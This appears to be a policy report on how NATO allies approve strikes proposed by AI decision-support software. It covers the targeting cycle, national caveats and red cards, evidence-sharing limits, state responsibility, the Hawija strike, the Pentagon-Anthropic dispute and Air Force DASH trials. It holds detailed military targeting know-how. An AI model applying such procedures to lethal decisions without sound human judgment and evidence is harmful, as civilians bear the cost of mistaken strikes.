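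5. Answerability. A particular person, known in advance, must explain the decision afterwards to someone who can impose consequences, with records good enough to test the explanation. She must also have had the other four conditions, because otherwise the armed forces have merely chosen in advance whom to blame.

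## How do allies approve a strike that AI has proposed?

In a NATO operation, an officer who clicks "accept" on a strike proposed by AI would send it into the targeting cycle, not fire a weapon. The targeting cycle is the formal procedure by which a headquarters chooses, checks, approves, strikes and assesses targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a line written in March 2026 by Admiral Brad Cooper, then leading American forces in the Middle East, that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In an alliance there is no single final decision, because a strike needs the consent of several people who answer to different governments.

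NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, 2021) sets out the procedure. It is guidance, and member states can record reservations to it. The United States recorded ten, including one that reserves the right to follow American doctrine in NATO targeting. The text predates NATO's purchase of Maven by more than three years. NATO's planning doctrine, *AJP-5*, cites what looks like a later version of the underlying targeting policy, so some details may have changed.

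### What people approve before the launcher appears

Much of the approving happens in advance. The cycle has six phases.

| Phase | What happens | In the launcher example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent, objectives and guidance | The North Atlantic Council, where all member governments sit, approves broad target sets. The joint force commander, who runs the operation, turns political guidance into a plan. | The Council has, or has not, approved missile forces as a target set. |
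| 2. Target development | Analysts identify, locate and describe possible targets. A board validates them and puts them on a list. | Somebody should examine the sources. |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match targets with weapons or other means and estimate side effects. | Ally B's battery comes up as the best weapon. |
| 4. Commander's decision | The commander approves a prioritised list and assigns the targets on it. | A named commander accepts or rejects the strike. |
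| 5. Mission planning and execution | Units plan and carry out the attack. | Ally B's gunners fire. |
| 6. Assessment | Staff judge the effect, track civilian casualties and recommend whether to strike again. | Somebody finds out what the shells hit. |

The validation check in phase 2 should catch the flaw in the launcher proposal. Intelligence staff first run a quality control to see whether other specialists agree about what the target does. Operations staff then lead the validation and must confirm, among other things, that the sources behind the target are accurate and credible. An analyst with a day to check the sources would probably discover that both reports on the launcher came from one drone video.

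The amount of checking depends on how a target turns up, and few analysts would have a day for it. In deliberate targeting, staff work on targets that they know exist, often days or weeks ahead, as Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) explain in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, written for the British think tank RUSI. Staff may schedule the attack or keep the plan ready until somebody finds the target. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that emerge during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. Staff may have already done some or none of the work on such a target, and must finish it with whatever people and sensors they can redirect.

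A time-sensitive target is one that commanders put ahead of others because they consider it so important and fleeting. Staff may handle it by either method. The joint force commander designates such targets within the sets that the Council has approved. A matrix in the plan records who may approve an attack on each kind of target and how much collateral damage they may accept. NATO acknowledges that these attacks may require commanders to accept more risk. A missile launcher that may soon drive away is a clear example. If the matrix has a row for launchers, the member governments agreed to attacks on launchers months ago and don't need to review this one.

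The cell that handles time-sensitive targets must include experts in fires, intelligence and targeting. It need not include a lawyer, although NATO names timely access to legal and political advisers as a condition of success.

Some attacks bypass the procedure. A unit may always defend itself, and it may also carry out what NATO calls combat engagement, an attack under its rules of engagement when an encounter is too immediate for deliberate or dynamic targeting. If the launcher were about to fire at Ally B's battery, the gunners would be unlikely to wait for a board. The law of armed conflict would still bind them, but most of the people described below would have no part in the decision.

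### From the proposal to the decision

Suppose the matrix includes launchers and the joint force commander has the authority to approve attacks on them. The steps below continue from the seven that led to the proposal. In practice, staff work on several steps at once.

8. Positive identification. Intelligence staff must reach reasonable certainty about what the vehicle is and where it is. They point more sensors at it, and certified specialists measure its exact coordinates, a skill that NATO borrows from its member states. A drone then keeps the vehicle in view, so that the identification still holds when the shells arrive. *Unresolved doubt should stop the strike, and so should losing sight of the vehicle.*
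9. The lists. Targeting staff compare the vehicle with the no-strike list, which holds places and things that law or policy protects, such as hospitals. They also consult the restricted list of valid targets that commanders may attack only on stated conditions. *A no-strike entry blocks the attack until the responsible authority removes it, and a restriction holds until the authority that imposed it lifts it.* A school near the track would not by itself protect the launcher, but it would affect the next step.
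10. Collateral damage estimate. Certified analysts estimate the civilian casualties and damage to expect from a particular weapon, fired in a particular way at a particular time. NATO uses the American method. Data on a weapon often stays with the states that own it, so Ally B may have to supply the figures for its own shells. *An estimate above the commander's limit takes the decision out of his hands and moves it up to a superior.* Below the limit, he must still judge whether the harm would be excessive.
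11. Legal adviser. Her question is "could we?" She tests the proposal against the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's permissions, and may ask for more intelligence. *She advises and has no veto.* But NATO requires formal records of advice, so a commander who ignores hers leaves evidence.
12. Policy adviser. His question is "should we?" A lawful strike may still be unwise, for instance because the district borders a neutral state or because peace talks open tomorrow. *He too can only advise.*
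13. National consent. Ally B's representative at the headquarters checks whether her government allows its guns to attack this target. *Her refusal withdraws the battery.*
14. Target engagement authority. This is the power to approve an attack on a given kind of target, and the plan names the commander who holds it. *He can reject the proposal for any reason.* Ally B's gunners keep their own legal duties even after he approves, and should call off the attack if they learn that the vehicle is a timber lorry.

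A proposal that exceeds the joint force commander's authority goes to SHAPE, where staff boards examine it. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who heads Allied Command Operations, then approves it, rejects it or passes it to the Council.

Having several people check a proposal is reassuring only if they have different information. If four checkers each catch half of all bad proposals, independently of one another, one in sixteen gets through. But if all four read the same four-sentence summary, and the summary leaves out the flaw, they may let every such proposal through. In the launcher example, the identification staff are the people most likely to open the video and see that the vehicle is carrying logs. The lawyer, the policy adviser and the national representative ask good questions about the strike, but they take for granted that the vehicle is a launcher.

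### When an ally refuses

NATO treats national guidance on targets as a sovereign right. A contributing state can post an official called a national approval authority at SHAPE or the joint headquarters, with her own legal, policy and targeting advisers. She applies the state's national caveats, which are its limits on the use of its forces or data, and can veto its participation in a particular strike. Officers have long called this official a red-card holder. NATO removed the term from its doctrine in 2021 but kept the function. If a target exceeds her delegated authority, she must refer it to her government. Tollast and colleagues note that ministers and senior officials still decide on very sensitive targets, so the front must stay in contact with the top of a defence ministry.

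Ally B's red card withdraws only its own guns. The launcher remains an approved target, and planning software can re-rank the other batteries in seconds and propose Ally C's. A state that objects to the attack itself, whoever carries it out, has to persuade the others or raise the matter in the Council, which decides by consensus. A state is in a stronger position if the launcher is on its own territory, because NATO needs its consent to target anything there.

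In the Kosovo war of 1999, objections from an allied government kept some targets from being bombed at all. France's president, Jacques Chirac, said at the end of the war that bridges in Belgrade were still standing because France had opposed bombing them. The United States issued separate, American-only orders for its stealth bomber missions. An alliance may therefore not have a single approval process, even when officials describe one.

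Agreement among allies also takes time. In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, Mike Hart (2025), a retired British air vice-marshal and intelligence officer, writes that NATO struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day in the Libya campaign of 2011. He blames a shortage of trained staff, systems that couldn't handle data fast enough, and the legal and policy friction of an alliance. Hart, who now advises the cloud computing company Oracle, wants a digital system with more than ten times the capacity. He doesn't separate the causes, so we can't tell from his figure how much of the delay came from allies saying no. Some friction is also useful, because a dispute between allies may be the only time anyone examines a target.

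A state can also refuse much earlier, by withholding the data that others use to propose strikes. WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence* (2025) replays a CNN report that Britain had suspended some intelligence sharing with the United States in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on suspected drug boats there violated international law. This refusal could only keep some British information out of the campaign, since it was not a veto inside a coalition headquarters. The strikes continued, and by 21 November 2025 American forces had carried out 21 of them and killed 83 people.

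On a shared network, a state could refuse in the same way by changing a tag on its data. It would have more trouble taking back information that software had already merged with other states' reports.

### What software changes at the checks

Software can change these checks as well as the proposal being checked. Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn wrote *Coalition Operations* in September 2026 for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper examines four uses of AI decision support among allies, and its main example is the American Maven Smart System.

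A common operating picture helps with identification and the lists. If everyone works from one map, a targeting officer can see at once that another ally has a patrol in the wood, or that the track runs past a hospital. NATO already keeps its target lists and folders in a single system. But a common map also spreads mistakes. Once the merged record contains a launcher, every ally sees it on screen, so their agreement is little evidence that the launcher is really there.

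Targeting support systems show the commander the target folder, the damage estimate and the available weapons together. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Many of the other 1,980 were presumably copying, phoning and formatting. Some must also have looked at the evidence as they worked, and the comparison doesn't count any errors they caught.

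Foreign disclosure is the process of deciding which secrets a state will release to which allies. It determines what the approvers can see, although it is not listed among the targeting checks. An official has to apply complex guidance to each image or report, and allies' classification rules conflict. CSET sees an advantage in software that tracks the guidance and speeds up the decision. With such software, Ally B's representative might receive the drone video while the launcher is still there.

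The fourth use is translation. Language barriers have contributed to near-fatal incidents in the field, according to CSET, so real-time translation could save lives. But it adds another step between the approver and the evidence. Ally B's representative could be reading a machine translation of a machine summary of a merged record, with no way of knowing whether the word "suspected" was lost along the way.

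CSET is hopeful about all four uses and considers the main obstacles political or bureaucratic. An earlier article, *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), warned that AI might worsen the old difficulties of fighting alongside allies. So far, both views have some support. Some bureaucratic obstacles have eased; for example, NATO Maven received full security approval in a year, while accreditation on American networks can take 18 months. The political obstacles may be growing, because allied governments face a backlash over contracts with American technology companies, and some are publicly seeking "sovereign" AI.

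### Turning caveats into rules

Staffs have tracked national caveats in what CSET calls "enormous spreadsheets". An officer reviewing a proposed strike has to find the right rows and may be reading an outdated version. Software can look up the caveats if someone first turns each one into a rule.

Take an invented caveat: Ally B's guns may not fire at anything within 500 metres of a school unless its defence ministry approves. Staff would split this into parts that a program can compare with a proposal:

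- the owner (Ally B) and the means (artillery);
- the condition (a school within 500 metres of the target);
- the consequence (hold the proposal and alert Ally B's representative);
- the person who can lift the restriction (a named official at the ministry).

When the planning software evaluates Ally B's battery, it measures the distance from the vehicle to the nearest school in its database. The battery stays in the ranking if that distance is 800 metres, but at 300 metres the software holds the proposal and sends the alert. NATO's rules for restricted targets already use a similar format, since each restriction must state precisely what it limits, how long it lasts and who may lift it.

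Using software to check caveats could prevent more errors than one might expect. Suppose that five caveats apply to a typical proposal, and that a tired officer applies each one correctly 98 per cent of the time. She would mishandle at least one caveat in about 10 per cent of proposals (1 − 0.98^5). Software with the right rules and data would mishandle none. This reliability also matters politically, because a government is more likely to lend its forces if it trusts the headquarters to respect its conditions.

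The remaining errors come from mistyped rules or missing data. If someone types 50 metres instead of 500, the software will apply the wrong distance to every proposal until somebody notices. If the database lacks a village school that opened last year, the rule will allow a strike that it should block. Some caveats are also hard to write as rules. If a government lends its guns only for attacks "necessary to defend the alliance", someone has to judge whether each attack qualifies. Staff can have the program send every such case to a person, which slows the decision, or they can replace the phrase with a number that the government never agreed to.

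Programmers must also decide what happens when a check does not finish. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an opinion piece from October 2026, describes two hypothetical allied machines that run the same approved code. Both need a verification result before they recommend releasing a sensor track to another system. One machine is busier, runs out of time and follows its fallback instruction, so the two produce different outputs although nobody has hacked either. When the unfinished check concerns a caveat, the fallback should be to hold the proposal and call a person.

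The same piece cites an experiment in which researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a language model with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. After they changed how the computer grouped its calculations, all 1,000 answers matched. The result is a good reason to write caveats as ordinary rules rather than leave a language model to interpret them, although variation in a text is not a military error.

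A coded caveat is also harder for the commander to notice than a red card. When a representative refuses, the commander knows that an ally objected, and he may ask why. If the software drops Ally B's battery from the ranking, he sees Ally C's at the top and may never learn that Ally B would have refused.

### Who may see the evidence

Access controls work much like coded caveats. The software compares the tags on each image or report with the user's nationality, clearance and role, and shows the item in full, shows a reduced version or hides it. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice* describes allied surveillance data as fragmented and selectively shared, and recommends cloud systems in which each state keeps ownership of its data and controls who gets it. Without that control, some states would share less, and the approvers would have even less evidence.

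NATO doctrine restricts target material to users with a strict need to know, but it also says national representatives should have access to any targeting study or list at their level. A representative can have access to a list without seeing the evidence behind it. For example, Ally A might release its drone video to the headquarters but withhold it from Ally B, because the picture would reveal how good the camera is. Ally B's representative would then see a position, a label, a score of 0.9 and a summary that mentions two sources. She could refuse the strike, but she would lack the information that would give her a reason to. Both sources are the same video, but the person who could explain this works for Ally A, and she may not know that he exists.

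Allies kept secrets from each other long before AI, and their officers have always had to act on each other's word. But that word used to come from a person, so Ally B's officer could ring Ally A's liaison officer and ask how sure he was. No person wrote the merged record, and the liaison officer may understand it less well than the engineer who wrote the matching software.

Applying caveats better does not make up for this. A coded caveat prevents a strike that some government has forbidden, but shelling the timber lorry might break no caveat, and only someone who can see the evidence is likely to prevent it. A headquarters that automates caveats while restricting access to evidence will follow its members' wishes more closely but notice fewer of its own mistakes. Faster disclosure would partly solve this problem. Until then, an approver who can't see the evidence for a proposal should refuse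 it or ask for more, though doing so thirty times a day would require a commander who accepts the delays.

### Jamming the launcher, or looking again

The headquarters could also jam the launcher's radio link instead of shelling it. NATO includes non-lethal engagements in the same targeting cycle because a badly timed one can have unintended consequences. Jamming might block a local ambulance service's radios or warn the launcher's crew. Staff would also find the side effects harder to estimate, since NATO has no agreed equivalent of the collateral damage estimate for non-physical effects. A cyber attack on the launcher's network would remain under the control of the state that owned the tool, and NATO might have no authority over it.

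Redirecting a sensor requires much less approval than a strike. A collection board in the headquarters allocates surveillance aircraft and drones, and because moving one is not an attack, nobody needs target engagement authority or a damage estimate. However, the drone stops watching something else, and its owner's caveats still apply. For the officer with the doubtful proposal, redirecting a sensor may be the most useful response. A confirming report from a separate source would make a real launcher far more likely, and a clear view of the logs would rule one out.

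## Whose rules apply when allies disagree, and who is responsible?

Suppose nobody checks the vehicle again. Ally A's drone has filmed it, and Ally A's software has labelled it a launcher. A commander from a third state approves the strike, using a network that shows him anything above a certain score. Ally B's gunners fire and hit the vehicle, which turns out to be a timber lorry with its driver asleep in the cab. Each of the three can say, with some justification, that they relied on the other two.

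### The authority gap

*The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) argues that NATO has standardised how its members' machines connect but not the authority under which the machines act. Each state sets its own conditions for permitting lethal action. NATO's principles require AI systems to be accountable and governable, but they contain no such conditions, so they don't settle which of two allies prevails when their conditions differ.

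Oktenli imagines three allies that share one kill chain. The first requires a person to authorise each engagement. The second lets a weapon engage by itself inside an area a commander has approved beforehand, and the third treats the same action as routine self-defence. The weapon acts before anyone can ask which rule applies, and the first ally learns afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules forbade. Oktenli fears that one member's permissive threshold will commit the whole coalition, whereas the usual fear between rivals is that one side will misread the other's automated response as an attack.

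He concedes that this is not yet a crisis. His evidence that the allies differ is also weaker than his example suggests. He contrasts the American directive with a 2021 German coalition agreement, but that agreement rejects only weapons that operate entirely without human control, and the government formed under it left office in 2025.

Oktenli names three candidates for responsibility and points out that nobody has designated any of them in advance. The state whose platform struck is the easiest to identify, because its soldiers fired. But it may know the least about the target, because a gun battery receives coordinates and a short description. The state whose data cued the strike knows its own sensor and may know that its detector confuses timber lorries with launchers, but it may not know that a strike took place.

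His last candidate is the commander who set the threshold when configuring the network. If the commander lowers the score at which a vehicle counts as a launcher from 0.9 to 0.7, the network will propose more strikes on real launchers and more on lorries, and he will have contributed to both kinds of strike without seeing either.

Under international law, several states can be responsible for the same wrongful act, so there is no need to choose among the three. The greater danger is that the strike was indefensible even though each of them did its part acceptably.

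### Does the coalition commander settle the matter?

Oktenli argues that a coalition's commander cannot be relied on to resolve such disagreements, because autonomous kill chains are meant to act faster than a commander can deliberate. He contrasts them with NATO's phased targeting cycle, which works at a commander's pace.

That fairly describes decisions about single targets, but it leaves out how much a commander decides beforehand. A commander who issues permissions through the plan's approval matrix has exercised authority over every strike that later falls within them. He is therefore still among those responsible when decisions are fast, and Oktenli's own third candidate is such a commander.

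A commander could not settle whose rules apply, even with plenty of time. States that lend forces to NATO give its commanders limited control over them but keep full command. Those forces remain bound by their national laws, and each state can use a "red card" to refuse a task. So although the commander can forbid Ally B's gunners to fire, he cannot make it lawful for them to fire when their government prohibits it.

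It may also be unclear whose behalf he is acting on. In 2011 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, adopted articles that attribute the conduct of forces lent by a state to an international organisation if the organisation has "effective control" over that conduct. A state could therefore argue that a strike under NATO command was NATO's act. NATO is not a party to the Geneva Conventions, so the victims would be worse off if this argument succeeded.

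### When a person still approves

Oktenli writes about weapons that act faster than anyone can review. With an AI decision-support system, however, a person can still stop the strike, and Ally B's representative can apply Ally B's rules before its guns fire. This closes much of the gap if she has enough time and can see the evidence.

Part of his argument still applies, because the network applies a threshold before Ally B's representative sees anything. Suppose Ally A's rules let staff propose any vehicle that scores at least 0.7, while Ally B's require 0.9. Suppose also that 60 vehicles reach 0.7 in a day, and 20 of those reach 0.9. If the network uses Ally A's threshold, she receives 60 proposals, 40 of which her own state's rules would have excluded. She can refuse them all, but she has a third as much time for each proposal as she would with 20. Unless the screen shows which threshold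 was used, she may not know that it was looser than her own state's.

An article in The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, describes an Australian commander in a similar position. He receives a strike recommendation from a partner's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. A partner's intelligence staff, whom he has never met, spent sixteen hours piecing together the target's movements. He has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and his legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are operating to "their standard or ours". After getting an answer, he asks the partner's staff a question and authorises the strike. It goes well, but he thinks about it for six months afterwards.

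According to the article, the commander answers to Australian law whatever tool he uses. The article also claims, without a source, that in practice Australians work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. If that is right, having a person approve each strike does not ensure that the person's own national rules govern it.

### What the law asks of each state

The law of armed conflict binds each state separately, and joining a coalition does not reduce a state's duties. The Cove points out that the American, British and NATO phrases about human judgment and control all rest on the same legal duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and differ mainly in the procedures, training and records they imply. So the allies share a legal minimum but disagree about how to meet it and what to require beyond it.

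On a shared network, the people who plan an attack and those who decide on it may belong to different states, but they must all take feasible precautions. Anyone able to cancel or suspend the attack must do so once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A state may generally rely on an ally's intelligence if it has good reason to trust that intelligence, because coalitions could hardly fight otherwise. But if a state's representative had time to ask for the drone video and didn't, that state will struggle to show that it did everything feasible.

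A different rule covers helping somebody else's breach. Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, adopted in 2001, makes a state responsible for aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act on two conditions:

- the assisting state knows the circumstances of the wrongful act;
- the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state had committed it itself.

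The articles are not a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as customary law, which binds all states. Under the second condition, an ally that never joined a treaty is not responsible for helping another state breach it. According to the commission's commentary, the assisting state must also intend to facilitate the wrongful act, though lawyers dispute how much this requires. The aid need not be essential, so a video that located the target could easily qualify.

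Article 16 also requires a wrongful act by the assisted state. If Ally B did everything feasible and made an honest, reasonable mistake about the lorry, many lawyers would say it had not broken the law of armed conflict. Ally A would then have assisted no wrongful act, even if one of its engineers knew that the detector was mistaking lorries for launchers. The authority gap may therefore leave neither state responsible, because one had the relevant knowledge and the other made the decision.

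A lawyer for the driver's family would probably argue that Ally A had breached its own duty of precaution, because its staff helped plan the attack. That argument would be strong if Ally A's analysts had prepared the target folder, but weaker if Ally A had only supplied a video feed that other states' software turned into a proposal.

### What an ally knows about its own data

If a liaison officer hands over a photograph of a house because an ally wants to bomb it, his government knows what the photograph is for. Ally A's position is less clear. It knows that it sends video to the network and that the headquarters uses some of it for strikes, but not that matching software has combined a particular frame with another report and proposed an attack.

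Reading Article 16 to require knowledge of the particular strike seems too generous, because a state could then avoid responsibility simply by automating its data sharing. A state can also know about a pattern. If Ally A learns that a partner repeatedly attacks a certain kind of target unlawfully, it knows a good deal about how the next video will be used. Britain's reported decision to suspend some intelligence sharing over American boat strikes makes sense as a precaution in this kind of situation. The International Committee of the Red Cross goes further, arguing that the duty to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions forbids a state to assist when it expects violations. The United States rejects that reading.

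The commentary to Article 16 generally excuses a state that was unaware of the circumstances, even if it should have known them. In a 2016 paper for the think tank Chatham House, Harriet Moynihan argued that deliberately avoiding knowledge in the face of credible evidence should count as having it. A lineage tool like NATO Maven's, searched forwards from the source, could show Ally A which proposals had used its video. Under Moynihan's standard, a government that could run this search and chose not to would find it harder to plead ignorance, so some governments may prefer a network that keeps poorer records.

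Ally A's software also attached the label "missile launcher" to the picture it supplied. If Ally A had tested the detector in the invented district described earlier, it would know that most of the detector's labels there were wrong, but not which ones. Article 16 probably does not cover a failure to mention this. A data-sharing agreement could cover it by requiring each state to supply the known error rate with the label.

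### Hawija, 2015

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a building in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where Islamic State made vehicle bombs. The explosives inside detonated and devastated the surrounding district. At least 70 people died, and later research by the Dutch peace organisation PAX and its partners counted at least 85 civilian deaths. The Dutch government acknowledged its role only in 2019.

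AI decision support played no known part in the strike, and nobody had to decide in ninety seconds because it was deliberate targeting of a fixed building. The case shows how shared intelligence can divide responsibility even without AI or time pressure.

An independent Dutch commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported on the strike in January 2025. It found that the Netherlands had relied heavily on American intelligence and had little insight into the material used to choose the target. It also found that the Dutch could have known that civilians lived near the building, and it criticised the defence ministry for informing parliament poorly afterwards.

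The Netherlands had a red-card holder at the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar who could have withheld the Dutch aircraft, but he was judging a target that others had developed. The collateral damage estimate, which predicted no civilian deaths outside the building, followed the American method. That method leaves out secondary explosions, the largest danger of bombing a store of explosives, because analysts cannot predict them consistently. A representative who checked only that staff had applied the method correctly would have found nothing wrong.

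Oktenli's three candidates here are the Netherlands, which supplied the platform, the United States, which supplied most of the intelligence, and the American-led coalition, which ran the targeting procedure. The Netherlands was the main one held to account publicly, and survivors brought their claim against the Dutch state. That is partly fair, since Dutch pilots dropped the bombs and the Dutch representative could have refused. But the Netherlands had to explain the decision even though it had seen less of the evidence than the United States.

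The commission was not a court, so it could criticise the Dutch for what they could have known. The duty of precaution sets a similar standard, because it requires a state to seek whatever information it can feasibly get. Article 16 is poorly suited to judging the American role, because a claimant would have to show both that the Dutch strike was unlawful and that the United States knew the circumstances that made it unlawful.

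A future commission could also have trouble finding out why a target was chosen if the network used AI. People chose the target in Hawija, so an investigator could in principle ask them why. If software merged records on its own, there might be no one who remembers the merge, and investigators would depend on the software's logs, which might belong to a state unwilling to release them.

### The supplier's terms

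The company that makes the software can also set rules, in its contract or in the way it trains the model. In 2026 this led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using what it bought for any lawful purpose, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* recounts. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

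The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, permanently blocked the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also found that the company had no back door into models deployed in national security systems and its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

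On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", whether hostile or not. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after deployment. The majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its actions mattered rather than its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

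Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026: *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the ruling changes, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic's products from its own contracts, but the ruling does not bar them from the rest of the federal government.

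Both sides had a reasonable concern. A company may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable, and Anthropic's second restriction would have kept people involved in lethal decisions. But no electorate chose that restriction, and commanders need to know before a battle what their software will not do.

Neither side's terms would have helped the approver in the launcher example. A ban on fully autonomous weapons, as these reports describe it, would still let a model write a four-sentence summary for a person who then approves a strike. "Any lawful purpose" depends on the law, which differs among allies, so a use that is lawful for the United States may be unlawful for another state on the same network.

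A change of supplier may force a headquarters to replace a model it has tested and whose weaknesses it has learned, because of a dispute in which it had no part. The article in The Cove uses the dispute to argue that Australia should define when a decision-support system needs a new legal review, for instance after its model is retrained or replaced.

### Dependence on American software

If, as the appeals court reasoned, a company's power to train and update a model is a security risk for the Pentagon even when the company means well, then American software poses the same risk to a European headquarters. CSET reports that the American government's actions against Anthropic have deepened allies' doubts that they can rely on American suppliers.

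The Netherlands has begun to act on such doubts. In 2025 its parliament approved a motion for more independence from Palantir. In 2026 Derk Boswijk, the state secretary for defence, told members that a full alternative should be available within two years, according to a Euronews report carried by Investor.bg. AFCEA attributed the two-year demand to the parliament itself. Some members did later make that demand on 8 October, when Jagtenberg (2026) and two colleagues proposed, in *Motie van het lid Jagtenberg c.s. over een concrete tijdlijn*, asking the government for a concrete timeline to have an alternative ready within two years.

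By the end of October the Dutch defence ministry had set a target of mid-2028 for a sovereign military AI system but no date for ending its use of Palantir, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands aims to replace Palantir with sovereign military AI system by 2028* (2026). The ministry is also building a cloud for state secrets with KPN and Thales that can run in the ministry's own data centre without American companies, as Security.NL's *Boswijk* reports. Jagtenberg and Boujdaini (2026), in *Het artikel ‘Na Palantir gaat Defensie opnieuw in zee met een controversieel*, have asked where the ministry uses products from Anduril, another American company, and whether it plans to use more. Boswijk describes Dutch use of Palantir as very limited and small in scale, so the Netherlands may be an easier case than most.

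ECFR supports the case for independence with an example from Ukraine. Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, but Ukraine could not at first use them against targets inside Russia. American export rules covered the mission-planning software and data, so neither Ukraine nor the two suppliers could decide on such strikes without Washington's approval. ECFR also reports that European drone manufacturers cannot see substantial parts of the code in a new American system for operating drones, although its makers call it open source.

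Supporters of a common system answer that national ones would bring back the incompatibility that NATO has spent years trying to remove. Britain's £240 million agreement with Palantir specifies software that works with the company's systems in NATO and other allied states. Colonel David told AFCEA that companies from France, Germany, Finland and Britain have connected their products to NATO Maven, so adopting it need not exclude European suppliers. Smaller states may have little choice but to use a common system. Lin-Greenberg (2020) expected some allies to lack AI of their own, which would complicate both sharing the burden and fighting together.

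ECFR proposes a compromise in which every participating government can inspect the code and an independent multinational authority certifies and distributes it. The Linux Foundation plays a similar role in maintaining the core of a shared operating system. If the United States refuses, ECFR wants Europe and its closest partners to build their own architecture, though it admits the cost would be high.

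For human control, the compromise looks better than either a closed American system or 32 separate national ones. Under the compromise, Ally B's engineers could check how the software merges reports, and its government could object to a threshold before a war. The one advantage of a separate national system is a second opinion. If Ally B ran its own detector on the drone video and got "timber lorry", the disagreement would give its representative a reason to stop. But two detectors trained on similar images might make the same mistake, and Ally B's could not examine a video that Ally A refused to release. In 2015, for example, a Dutch-owned system would still have needed the American intelligence on Hawija.

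## How much time does a faster decision cycle leave for review?

Every check in the allies' procedure takes time, including getting a second opinion on a doubtful vehicle. Faster software can give the approver more or less time for these checks. Suppose Ally B's guns must fire within 30 minutes. If staff need 19 minutes to write a plan, the approver has 11 to examine it. If software writes the plan in one minute, she has 29. But if the headquarters uses the software to send her ten plans in that half hour, she has less than three minutes for each.

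Published speed figures rarely distinguish between these cases. Most measure how fast software produces a proposal, and some are goals that nobody has met yet.

### The Air Force's trials

The most detailed public measurements come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments the US Air Force began in Las Vegas in 2025. In each experiment, teams of programmers, mostly from private companies, have about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a battle. Battle managers try the tools in a simulation, and the Air Force compares the results with what people achieve unaided. A larger trial in May 2026, called MASH, linked tools from the first three experiments.

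| Trial | Task | Without AI | With AI | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and permissible | No time given | One-seventh of the time | Software erred about as often as people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best weapon for a target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | About as many errors as people; one tool about 70% valid |
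| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write a complete plan | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | People 48% valid; best tool 97% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes (one crew) | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | No figure given |

In DASH 1, American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with new AI software. According to the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the software suggested what to do about an object, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, within limits like the rules of engagement. It produced three times as many valid answers as the crews had alone. Because the run with AI came second, practice may explain some of the gain. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making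 ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* adds that the scenarios were unclassified, which let the companies take part. The reported seven-fold speedup is still one of the more useful figures, because it measures people and software working together.

The accounts of DASH 2 disagree about the size of the speed-up. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used the times in the table, which Major General Robert Claude supplied, to calculate that the software wrote plans 400 times as fast as humans. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described a sixteen-fold gain, and a battle manager put the unaided time at about ten minutes. Sixteen minutes is 120 times as long as eight seconds, so Ohlund was presumably timing something else,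 perhaps including the crew's own choice. Readers need to know where the timing ended to interpret either figure.

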